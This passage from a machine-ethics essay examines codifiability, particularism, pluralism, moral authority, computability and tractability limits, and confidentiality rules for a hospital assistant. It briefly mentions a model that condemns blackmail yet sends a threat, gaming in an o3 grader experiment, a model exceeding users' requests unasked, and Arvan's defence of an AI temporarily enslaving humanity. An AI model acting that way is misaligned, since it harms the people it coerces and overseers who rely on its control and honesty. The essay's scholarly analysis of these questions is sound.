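2. However carefully she wrote the rules, she would eventually meet a case where following them to the letter seemed wrong to her, even though she had not changed her mind.
3. Therefore, her knowledge is not a set of rules.

The argument depends on the second premise, which McDowell does not prove. He cites Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and says that codification should seem implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour. The hospital's rule about telling patients their diagnosis fits the experience he describes, because it kept needing new exceptions. But the list of exceptions could still be finite, even though it has kept growing so far.

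McDowell spends more effort on the objection that acting rationally requires consistency, which seems to require a rule that settles what counts as doing the same thing again. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on as before. What he wrote up to 1,000 fits both this continuation and the usual one, so it could not show which he would follow. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If arithmetic can depend on this and still be rational, he argues, so can ethics.

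This removes one reason for thinking that morality must be codifiable, but it doesn't show that morality isn't codifiable, because the same point applies to adding 2, which any computer can do.

McDowell's account of kindness poses a greater problem for engineers who hope to automate one virtue at a time. Someone who only avoided hurting people's feelings would not be kind, because another person's rights sometimes matter more. If a patient's infection endangers his wife, sparing him an embarrassing conversation is wrong. To identify when other considerations outweigh feelings, a system must also recognise fairness, honesty and whatever else could matter. McDowell therefore treats the virtues as a single sensitivity. If he is right, a check that stops results from going to the wrong address is useful, but it does not make a system partly kind.

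### Dancy's reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) offers an explanation of why the exceptions might never end. Dancy is a holist about reasons: he thinks a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing, or even against, in another. For example, a nurse's enjoyment of sitting with a lonely patient is another reason for the visit, but if she enjoys teasing a confused patient, her enjoyment makes the teasing worse. Dancy's wider position is particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

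Ross did not accept holism for his basic duties. As Furlan (2024) explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Ross's principles allow exceptions only when they conflict with one another, and a promise is still a reason to do what was promised even when a stronger duty overrides it. The programs based on Ross's theory were built on the same assumption. In MedEthEx, satisfying a duty more fully could never count against an action.

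Holism rules out fixed weights but not computation. Let *e* be how much the nurse enjoys herself, and let *h* be 1 if she does so at somebody's expense and 0 if not. No fixed weight for *e* works, because the weight would have to be positive when *h* is 0 and negative when *h* is 1. The formula *e* × (1 − 2*h*) handles both cases, giving +*e* in the first and −*e* in the second.

A particularist will answer that other facts can again reverse whether a consideration counts for or against an action. Perhaps the patient started the teasing and is enjoying it too. To show that morality cannot be codified, the particularist must therefore also show that no finite list covers all such facts. Dancy's examples make this plausible but do not establish it.

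Some trained systems already allow for considerations that support an act in one context and oppose it in another. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) describes one such system, Kaleido, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates 100 considerations, including honesty and the friend's well-being, and discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones. It then labels each of the rest as supporting the act, opposing it, or doing either depending on context.

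### Machines that need no stated rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied the case against codification to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, that a computer can only follow rules, and that a computer therefore cannot exercise the judgement that killing in war requires.

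The argument uses "rules" in two senses. A neural network follows rules of arithmetic, not moral rules, and McDowell's argument gives no reason to think that a system built from arithmetical rules could not judge well.

Purves and his colleagues also argue that even a machine that learned to judge well would not act for the right reasons. It would be like a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so because he hates their race. This objection concerns faculties the machine lacks, so it does not depend on whether morality can be codified. It also matters in practice, because an agent that does the right thing for the wrong reason may stop doing it when circumstances change, as the experiment with o3 and its grader suggests.

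Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked particularism itself in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their argument is roughly this:

1. People learn words such as "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases.
2. They could not do so unless the acts to which a word applies had something in common that a learner could pick up.
3. Therefore, some pattern connects the ordinary facts of a case with the moral verdict, and a principle could in theory express it.

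McDowell had already considered a similar idea. He thought a hidden formula would make learning more mysterious, because a pupil would have to guess the whole formula from a few cases and some discussion of them. He proposed instead that teaching changes which situations the pupil sees as similar, and that this works because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life.

Jackson and his colleagues can accept this explanation and still argue that what people find similar must follow a pattern. They seem right about that. But the pattern might be too long to write down, or we might be able to describe it only by referring to human reactions. In either case, nobody could give an engineer a usable list of rules.

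A trained model can learn a pattern that nobody has stated, so the objection that a machine would need a complete moral code does not apply to it. But it is hard to tell whether the model has learned the pattern people follow or a different one that has matched it so far. Delphi gave many sensible verdicts and then approved of genocide, much as Wittgenstein's pupil adds 2 correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004. On McDowell's account, a shared human nature keeps people from diverging like this, but a model has only the text and choices of people who share that nature.

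The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the survey *Beyond Verdicts*, thinks models have learned a great deal from this. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he recalls mostly considering machine ethics a waste of time as a technical field before about 2022. He now believes current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Yet he agrees with the particularists that people cannot write rules for every situation an AI agent will face. His comparison with the median human is an informed impression rather than a measurement, but if moral competence required a rule book, it would be hard to explain why such an experienced sceptic came to this view.

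Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his own research has mostly concerned the ability. *Artificial Persons* (2026) similarly concedes that nobody yet knows how to turn models' moral understanding into wise action.

McDowell would question whether that understanding is complete. He held that nobody can see a situation exactly as a virtuous person does and still act badly. To a brave person, for example, the danger does not count as a reason to run away. Someone who knows what courage requires but runs sees the situation less clearly than the brave person does. By this standard, a model that writes that blackmail is unethical and then sends the threat understands ethics less well than its statement suggests.

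### Arvan's trilemma

A system can do without a complete list of rules and still have to interpret words such as "harm" and "consent". The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that designers have three options, each with a serious drawback:

- **Fixed meanings.** Programmers might define respect for humanity as never using force against anyone who is not using force themselves. A robot that obeyed this definition could not drag somebody off an unsafe bridge.
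- **Flexible meanings.** The machine might interpret its principles in ways that excuse terrible acts. A psychopath who watches an enemy drown can tell himself that he isn't killing anyone. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm decides to enslave them for their own protection.
- **Meanings learned from human behaviour.** The machine would probably learn people's moral failings along with their virtues, and greater abilities could make those failings more damaging.

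Arvan thinks adding exceptions to fixed meanings doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about the exceptions too. For example, programmers could forbid the machine from ever interpreting "protect" in a way that permits enslavement. But Arvan thinks temporarily enslaving humanity would be justified if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. He expects some readers to disagree, and he uses that disagreement as part of his case against fixing the meaning in advance.

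Arvan thinks ethical AI may still be possible. He argues that people manage the problem by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another over how to apply their principles. He thinks AI could use a similar process, and might do so more reliably than people because it has more processing power.

Designers can also combine the options, as Anthropic does by mixing prohibitions with judgement. The third option is less bleak than it sounds because people's choices between replies reflect what they approve of, which is often better than what they do. A tired nurse might snap at a patient, but she is unlikely to pick the rude reply when she compares two for a training set.

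But trained models can still be too rigid or too free. Lazar reports that models push too hard for the people they advise to comply with rules, even absurd, unjust or illegitimate ones. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Combining the options lets designers choose where they want strictness and where they want judgement, but it can't make the same decision both completely predictable and fully flexible.

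### Value pluralism and the web of truth

None of these arguments explains why ethics would be harder to learn than other skills that people cannot put into rules. Queloz tries to explain this by comparing the way moral truths fit with one another to the way factual truths do.

Queloz begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Asked how a model could learn about the world from incomplete and partly false data, Amodei answered that true things are connected in a web that lies do not fit into. Queloz calls a set of truths systematic if they are consistent (none contradicts another) and coherent (they support one another well enough for some to follow from the rest).

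To show how this helps, he borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Someone has a list of facts about the grid, but the fact that the X is not in the right-hand column is missing. They can work it out from other facts on the list. The X is not in the top or bottom row, so it must be in the middle row, and it is not in the right-hand square of that row. The same method exposes errors, because a false entry will eventually conflict with the others.

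Value pluralists think that much of ethics is different. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and have no common scale. Queloz sets it out as four claims:

1. There are several distinct values, such as honesty, kindness and liberty, and they are not all versions of one master value.
2. Some of them conflict by their nature, so that even a single person with unlimited time could not fully realise them all.
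3. Many of them have no common unit, and no general rule or ranking settles every conflict between them.
4. We should therefore not expect truths about values to form one consistent and coherent system.

The third claim is compatible with making choices for good reasons. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that people can compare two things without measuring them on the same scale. For example, a doctor can have good reasons for thinking that honesty matters more than comfort for one patient, even though no fixed weighting of the two would settle the next case.

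Pluralists support the second claim by pointing to regret. If a person discovers that two of her factual beliefs conflict, she gives up at least one. But if the doctor decides to wait until morning to discuss the scan, he may be right and still regret the patient's sleepless night, because her claim to an early answer remains valid.

Queloz argues that a model will have more difficulty going beyond its training data in ethics than in geography, because moral truths are at least partly unsystematic. Where truths form a systematic web, a model can in principle use some of them to recover others. But in ethics, knowing that honesty favours telling the patient tonight, for instance, doesn't help a model work out how much kindness favours waiting, or which should take priority.

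Utilitarians would reject the argument's second premise, because they think all real values reduce to one, such as happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. Jeremy's sums make sense only if utilitarians are right. Many Kantians also deny that genuine moral obligations can conflict. Queloz makes his conclusion conditional on pluralism. He also says only that ethics will be "harder" for models, not that they cannot learn it.

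Queloz's own account of language models suggests a better reply. He thinks they probably make only limited use of the systematic character of truth, since their makers train them to predict words and please raters. If models learned so much about geography and medicine largely without this help, its absence should be less of an obstacle in ethics. Pluralism also leaves plenty of local structure to learn. Cases alike in every relevant way still call for the same treatment, and the many writings on honesty and kindness contain a great deal of evidence about how to weigh them.

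The argument is still useful as a warning about self-correction. A contradiction in mathematics proves that somebody has made a mistake, but two conflicting ethical considerations may both be genuine. Queloz criticises one project for filtering the moral requirements it extracted from a language model until they were consistent, because this could delete real conflicts. Any consistency tests that a hospital might run on its program should therefore flag it for outputting both "send it" and "don't send it", but not for reporting a reason for each.

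Pluralism also includes conflicts within one person, such as a doctor who feels torn between honesty and kindness. Disagreement between people is a separate problem. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of giving models values: collecting the opinions of a crowd, training on human feedback, and training on written principles. They argue that none of these can adequately justify a model's answers on questions where people reasonably disagree, or make those answers politically legitimate.

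### Who has to decide

Queloz also concludes that people should rely less on AI to make their practical decisions. He argues that when values conflict, the person who has to act must judge which is more important in that situation. For example, an adviser can list every consideration for someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, but she still has to work out which of them matter most to her, and may discover something about herself in doing so. Forming a factual belief, such as that Paris is west of Prague, doesn't require this kind of self-discovery.

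Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues from Queloz's premises that the personal nature of these decisions counts against personalised advisers, which are trained on the user's own values, and in favour of general ones. An adviser that tells a nurse what she herself finds most important takes over the part of the decision that Queloz says is hers. A general adviser can lay out the considerations and leave that part to her.

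Queloz's reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), took up her line of thought but argued that general advisers are limited too, because moral truth is unsystematic. Such an adviser still has to choose which considerations to mention and how to describe them, and it cannot derive their importance from a system of moral truths.

This exchange is about advice, whereas the hospital's program has to act. At eleven at night, there may be no nurse available to make the personal judgement Queloz has in mind. The hospital can still leave part of the decision to the patient by asking her in advance whether she wants results at once. That would work for a choice that mostly affects her, but not for one in which her interests conflict with her husband's.

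### Sparrow on moral authority

The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further than Queloz and concludes that machines cannot be ethical at all. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it recommends and sleeps well.

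Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow. They would not object if Adam used an app to calculate compound interest or followed a mechanic's advice about his car. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Adam can take advice, but the decision and any remorse remain his.
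2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice and banal on a tea towel.
3. A machine has no life that could give its words such weight. It also cannot feel remorse, so no decision is a decision *for it* in the way that Adam's is for him.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot have moral authority or act ethically, and no collection of moral statements could teach it to.

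Sparrow claims that moral questions are objective, but in a different way from scientific ones, because it matters who is answering. He says ethics is not just opinion, because people could not struggle over a dilemma unless some answers were better than others.

The first premise is persuasive, but it concerns responsibility, not whether the advice is correct. Adam would also be responsible if he followed a wise friend's advice. The second premise is true of some advice. Someone who has had to make the same decision about a parent can tell Adam what it is like to live with it, and he has reason to trust that person more than someone who is guessing. But other advice is good whoever gives it. If someone anonymously warned the hospital that a patient's husband reads her messages, the hospital would have a reason to be careful, whatever kind of life that person had led. Sparrow grants that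 general advice about moral theory can come from anyone, though he thinks it often fails to move people.

Whether advice from a machine can change people for the better is partly an empirical question. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) sets out the conditions under which moral advice can improve the person who receives it, and how to design artificial advisers accordingly. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of a professional ethicist. Sparrow could reply that they were rating how wise the words sounded. Scientific American describes how someone could ask a model for arguments in the style of Mother Teresa, which is close to Sparrow's tea towel example. The arguments might be good, but they would lack the authority that came from how she lived.

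Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "ethical" means. If acting ethically requires the capacity for remorse, today's machines probably cannot do it, and Sparrow struggles to imagine one that could. But that is the standard for what Moor calls a full ethical agent, and most people in machine ethics want something less. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. A hospital can agree with nearly everything he says about authority and still try to build a program that chooses well in this sense.

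However, it would have to accept Sparrow's view of who is responsible. He argues that if machines cannot face moral dilemmas, their designers and users do, including dilemmas they did not foresee. For example, if a hospital's program sends a cancer result to the wrong patient, the hospital itself has to apologize. Sparrow thinks that when the stakes are high enough, this responsibility may be a strong reason not to use AI.

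## Limits from computability and complexity

Sparrow's objection concerns the nature of machines. Computer scientists have also proved limits on what any machine can compute, however well it is built. Nallur and colleagues rely on the premise that no known limit makes it impossible to evaluate actions ethically, so their argument depends on whether these limits apply to ethics.

Some limits concern uncomputable problems, which computer scientists call undecidable if they have yes-or-no answers. Others concern intractable problems, which would take too long to solve.

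### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number does not. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might finish tomorrow.

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve this problem. The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written one:

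1. The program *H* takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly "finishes" or "runs forever".
2. A programmer uses *H* to write another program, *D*. It takes the text of a program and asks *H* what that program would do with its own text as input. If *H* answers "finishes", *D* deliberately runs forever. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops.
3. The programmer gives *D* its own text. If *H* answers that *D* finishes, *D* runs forever. If *H* answers that *D* runs forever, *D* finishes.

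*H* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof, which also works for lying. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first in the background and tells a patient a lie if and only if the first finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program will lie would therefore solve the halting problem.

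In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They want designers to use architectures that guarantee both that the system meets the standard and that it always stops.

### Two arguments against moral machines

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents a moral dilemma based on the halting problem. A notorious villain who says she has reformed has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the code. A robot must release her if the software will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and must otherwise keep her in custody. One choice is clearly right, and the robot has all the information that determines which.

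Yet no robot can get every such case right. The villain could take any program and write switch software that runs it for *n* steps when the incoming signal has *n* digits. The software sends the train toward the workers only if the program finishes within those *n* steps. Some signal will therefore cause a crash if and only if the program eventually finishes, so a robot that always judged such software correctly would solve the halting problem. Any real robot will misjudge some software or never finish judging it, which could leave an innocent engineer in custody forever.

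The moral part of this case is easy, because everybody agrees that the software should not kill the workers. The robot's difficulty is predicting what the code will do. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard could do better.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem more directly, against machines that learn their moral principles. Its argument is roughly this:

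1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, in the time available.
2. To be certain that a machine will do so, we would need a "Moral Checking Machine" that can tell whether it will always reach a decision.
3. Because of the halting problem, no such checking machine can exist.
4. Therefore, the machine cannot be a full moral agent.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine might always decide even if nobody can prove that it will. Designers can also guarantee a decision. The hospital could give its program two minutes to choose a reply and have it call a doctor if the time runs out. By the essay's standard, this would not count as acting morally, because the program would fall back on an action somebody chose beforehand. But a nurse who runs out of time and follows the emergency protocol does the same, and most people would think she acted well. The first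 premise is also too strict for people, who sometimes freeze.

### Checking one program at a time

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that, by Rice's theorem, no single procedure can tell for every program whether it has some property. The theorem doesn't rule out being able to tell for a particular program.

Engineers can therefore write programs that are easy to check. Suppose the hospital's program can send messages only through one short piece of code, which first confirms that the recipient is on the patient's list. A proof that nobody else will receive a result might be quite short. Proving anything similar about a language model with billions of parameters would be much harder, but the hospital can route the model's messages through the same code.

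Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The robot guard could likewise refuse to install the switch software until the engineer proved it safe. This policy would reject some harmless software, but a train would never hit the workers because the guard misjudged the code. Englert and colleagues also worried that governments would use their result to excuse a robot's war crime as provably unavoidable. That would be a poor excuse, since a government can choose not to deploy an unverified weapon.

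Without using the halting problem, Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, provisionally concluded that ethics is probably not computable in general, but is at least partly computable. In one of their example programs, injuring people and lying are wrong unless the person had an acceptable reason and responded in proportion. Reacting violently to a gentle invitation therefore counts as wrong, but lying to save the life of a falsely accused friend does not. They hoped that formalising the parts they could would clarify the nature of the rest.

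Strictly, the halting problem concerns computers with unlimited memory. A program on a real computer that receives no further input has only a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually either stop or repeat an earlier state. But 300 bits of memory allow 2<sup>300</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting to see which happens could take too long to be practical.

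### Thirty aid projects

Suppose a charity is choosing among 30 aid projects and wants the set that does the most good. If the benefits were independent, it could assess the projects one at a time and fund each one that does more good than harm. But benefits often interact. A clinic and a road to it are worth more together than separately, while a second clinic in the same village may add little. The charity then has to assess whole sets. Each project is either in or out, so leaving aside the option of funding nothing, there are

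2<sup>30</sup> − 1 = 1,073,741,823 sets

Comparing them all at one a second would take about 34 years. A fast computer helps, but every additional project doubles the work.

| Projects | Possible sets | Time at one set a second | Time at a billion sets a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes | A millionth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 billion years | 37 years |
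| 90 | About 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 39 billion billion years | 39 billion years |

In 2024 the philosopher Jakob Stenseke used the same arithmetic to introduce a survey of how hard ethics is to compute. His example was a salad bar with 30 ingredients, some of which taste good separately but horrible together.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. Choosing the best salad is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for it could be used to solve a large family of other problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

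### Stenseke's survey of moral theories

A consequentialist program has to compare combinations of actions, as the charity does. Jeremy, the utilitarian calculator, avoided this problem because its user supplied a short list of options. A consequentialist program also has to predict results, often with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each event depends on others. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. If the program has information about only part of its situation and must account for results indefinitely far into the future, finding the best plan is undecidable.

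Stenseke argues that following rules takes less computation only in some cases, although researchers often assume that it does in general. Suppose a program applies the Golden Rule by checking each of its possible actions against the preferences of everyone affected. With 10 actions and 50 affected individuals who have 20 preferences each, it needs 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 checks, which is trivial, but somebody first has to find out what those preferences are. The task becomes NP-hard if the program must find the rules that would produce the greatest total benefit while leaving nobody with a reason to break them.

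Stenseke approaches virtue ethics through learning, since virtuous people learn from experience. The no free lunch theorem limits what any learner can do without assumptions. For example, three days that can each be sunny or rainy have eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, every forecasting method is wrong half the time on average. A program that learns from nurses' replies must therefore rely on an assumption about which new cases resemble the old ones, and somebody has to justify that assumption morally.

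Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. His standard of perfection is high because he mostly considers exact solutions, which achieve whatever a moral theory treats as ideal, and asks how long they take in the worst case.

### Settling for good answers

The cases a machine handles in practice may be very different from the worst case. At eleven at night, the hospital's program can send the result, promise a call from a doctor, or wait. Comparing three options doesn't require a fast algorithm, although rating them may be very hard.

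The charity can also settle for a good set of projects. Suppose it can afford ten of the 30. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose them, but it could start with the best single project and keep adding whichever one improves the set most until it has ten. This takes only 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 assessments. If no project does harm and each adds less as the set grows, the method always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible benefit. This guarantee doesn't hold if the projects depend on one another. For example, if a clinic and the only road to it are each worthless without the other, the method may never choose either.

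Some problems are hard even to approximate. Stenseke describes a kindergarten manager who has more children than babysitters and must keep deciding which children to watch while the others misbehave. No fast method can guarantee a nearly optimal schedule for every problem of this kind, but designers can still use rules of thumb that lack such a guarantee. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that accounts for uncertainty about both outcomes and moral theories. The time and memory it needs probably grow exponentially, so it uses ethical rules of thumb to guide its search.

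People face these limits too. No charity director compares a billion sets of projects, and nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem. If falling short of perfection disqualified machines from making moral decisions, it would disqualify people as well.

Similar results did not prevent the automation of other subjects. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church separately proved that no program can tell, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is logically valid. Programs have since proved many difficult theorems, because doing so did not require one program that could settle every statement. Many planning problems are intractable in general, but computers play Go better than any human. Bayesian networks have helped with medical diagnosis and weather forecasting despite the worst-case results.

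Poor answers are harder to notice in ethics than in mathematics. When a program fails to prove a theorem, everyone can see that it hasn't produced a proof, but a charity that funds a mediocre set of projects may never learn that a better one existed. Stenseke also points out that anyone who accepts an approximation has to justify how far from the ideal it may fall. That is partly a moral question, because the people who would have benefited from the better set lose out.

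### What a moral theory can ask

Stenseke suggests that the results may count against moral theories as well as machines. If a theory requires an agent to do something that would take billions of years, perhaps the theory should change. His "moral tractability thesis" is that limits on computation constrain moral behaviour, so a theory meant to guide an agent should only require the agent to solve problems that it feasibly can. This is close to Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".

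The thesis also affects how much blame a mistake deserves. A nurse who misses an allergy after thirty seconds with a patient's record is less to blame than one who misses it after an hour. The mistake is even less excusable in a program that can read the whole record in a second, so we might reasonably demand more from it.

Some utilitarians would answer that their theory defines the best action without telling anyone to search for it. The best set of aid projects is still the best even if nobody can find it, and the charity can choose by simpler rules. This answer is compatible with Stenseke's suggestion, which applies to a theory only as a guide to action.

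*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) defines a limited agent's "moral regret" as the value of the best possible action minus the value of the action the agent chooses. An agent can save effort by treating people as groups or by looking fewer steps ahead. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the number of people and relationships the agent considers roughly halves how far ahead it can look.

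Their example is a moderator for a network of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Scores closer to zero are better, because they mean less polarisation and disagreement.

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
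| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, because it doesn't foresee the later backlash, and its regret is about 0.32. A moderator that looks ten steps ahead has zero regret because it makes the same choice as one with unlimited foresight, which shows that a limited machine can sometimes do exactly what a perfect one would.

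These scores depend on a formula for what is good, which somebody has to supply. Kanwal and colleagues argue that people with the same values may disagree because they divide their limited attention differently. That may explain some disputes, but someone who cares more about free speech than polarisation would reject the formula, and more computation would not change their mind.

The premise that no known limit makes ethical evaluation impossible is therefore false if evaluation means judging every case perfectly, but these results do not refute it if evaluation means judging most cases well. A hospital should distrust a supplier who promises that a program will always do the right thing or sells a test that can certify any program. But nothing in computability or complexity theory shows that the program must answer patients worse than the nurses do.

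## From a moral principle to a working system

A hospital that accepts an imperfect program still has to build one, and the precedents offer some advice. The Fortran team chose a narrow question they could test, and Dwork replaced an impossible standard of privacy with one a program can meet. Cyc is a warning against writing everything down by hand, and the Winograd schemas are a warning against trusting a test just because it is easy to mark. A designer building an assistant that answers messages from patients, relatives and staff can apply this advice to a single moral principle, such as "keep patients' confidences".

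### Who may learn what

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Changing any one of them can turn a proper disclosure into a breach. The hospital could therefore begin with a table like this:

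| Who asks | For what | On what terms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse treating the patient | Scan result | For the patient's care | Send it |
| A nurse on another ward | Scan result | No part in the patient's care | Refuse |
| The patient's husband | Scan result | She has agreed | Send it |
| The patient's husband | Psychiatric notes | She agreed only to scan results | Refuse |
| The patient's employer | Whether she is in hospital | None | Refuse, without confirming that she is a patient |

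The designers can take some of this from existing guidance. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, publishes *Disclosing patients' personal information*. It lets doctors assume consent when they share relevant information with others who provide direct care, as long as patients can find out how staff use their information and have not objected.

The complaint that the principle is underspecified no longer applies to the requests the table covers, but some of the table's rows are still moral decisions. For example, refusing to give a husband news about his wife unless she has agreed protects women whose husbands control them, but it also leaves many worried husbands without news.

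### Writing the exceptions

The General Medical Council calls confidentiality an important duty that "is not absolute". Doctors may disclose information when the law requires it, when disclosure would benefit a patient who lacks the capacity to consent, or when the public interest justifies it, for example to protect someone from a serious infection.

Engineers have a notation for duties with exceptions, called SLEEC rules (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). A SLEEC rule has a default followed by "unless" clauses. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, give priority to the last clause whose condition holds. The hospital's rule might be:

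```
IF someone asks for another person's result THEN refuse
UNLESS they are treating the patient or the patient has agreed
   IN WHICH CASE send it
UNLESS the patient has objected to their seeing it
   IN WHICH CASE ask the privacy officer in the morning
UNLESS somebody may be in danger
   IN WHICH CASE call the duty doctor now
```

Suppose a man has told the hospital not to share his results with his wife, and his infection endangers her. If she asks for them, the last two conditions both hold, and the assistant calls the doctor. If a programmer swapped those two clauses, her request would wait until morning, so their order is a moral decision.

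Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a full process for producing such rules:

1. The designers list what the system can perceive and do.
2. They meet lawyers, ethicists, users and others to turn principles into rules. Each principle gets a proxy, such as asking for a person's assent as a proxy for respecting their autonomy.
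3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Engineers build the rules into the system.
5. They verify that the design obeys the rules.

Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot for the home. One rule required it to call the emergency services if it found somebody on the floor. If the person did not agree, it could not call for several minutes. Another rule required it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The checking software found that the robot could not obey both rules if the alarm sounded soon after somebody refused help. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot always has time to call after a smoke alarm.

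The software check also showed that the robot would never call on behalf of an unconscious person, who cannot assent. The fix is to give the robot the ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone answers. The hospital's rule has a similar fault, because an unconscious patient cannot agree to the hospital telling his wife how he is. The hospital should add a clause that passes requests about such patients to a doctor, who can apply the GMC's exception for patients who lack capacity.

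The checks are feasible because they apply only to a small set of rules and a simplified model of the robot, so the theorems about checking arbitrary programs do not rule them out. This answers the complaint about intractability in this case, but the complaint about codifiability remains because nobody can tell when the list of exceptions is complete. Calinescu and colleagues admit this, and they count cancelling a project as a good outcome if its designers cannot produce acceptable rules.

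The law deliberately leaves some exceptions open. US privacy law lets health professionals disclose patient information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that the law defers to their professional judgement about what qualifies. According to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Info Related to Mental Health*, states differ on whether professionals are required or only permitted to warn people about a patient's threats. A hospital group that works in several states would need a different rule in each.

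A language model could help draft the rules, but somebody has to check its work. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those imposed duties on the wrong people. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but running without errors still doesn't show that code encodes the intended rule.

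The finished rules should also control what the model can see. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that limiting what reaches a model is more reliable than restraining it afterwards. An assistant that never receives a patient's psychiatric notes cannot reveal them, whatever the prompt. Relying on the model to refuse would be risky, because models vary widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful instructions, some of them about privacy, and found compliance rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%.

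### Test cases and an error rate

The hospital next needs test cases with expected answers. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* uses a template that changes one detail at a time. In one example, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and the person asking about it is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) adds a harder kind of case, in which the person asking, like the nurse from another ward, would have a right to the information in another setting.

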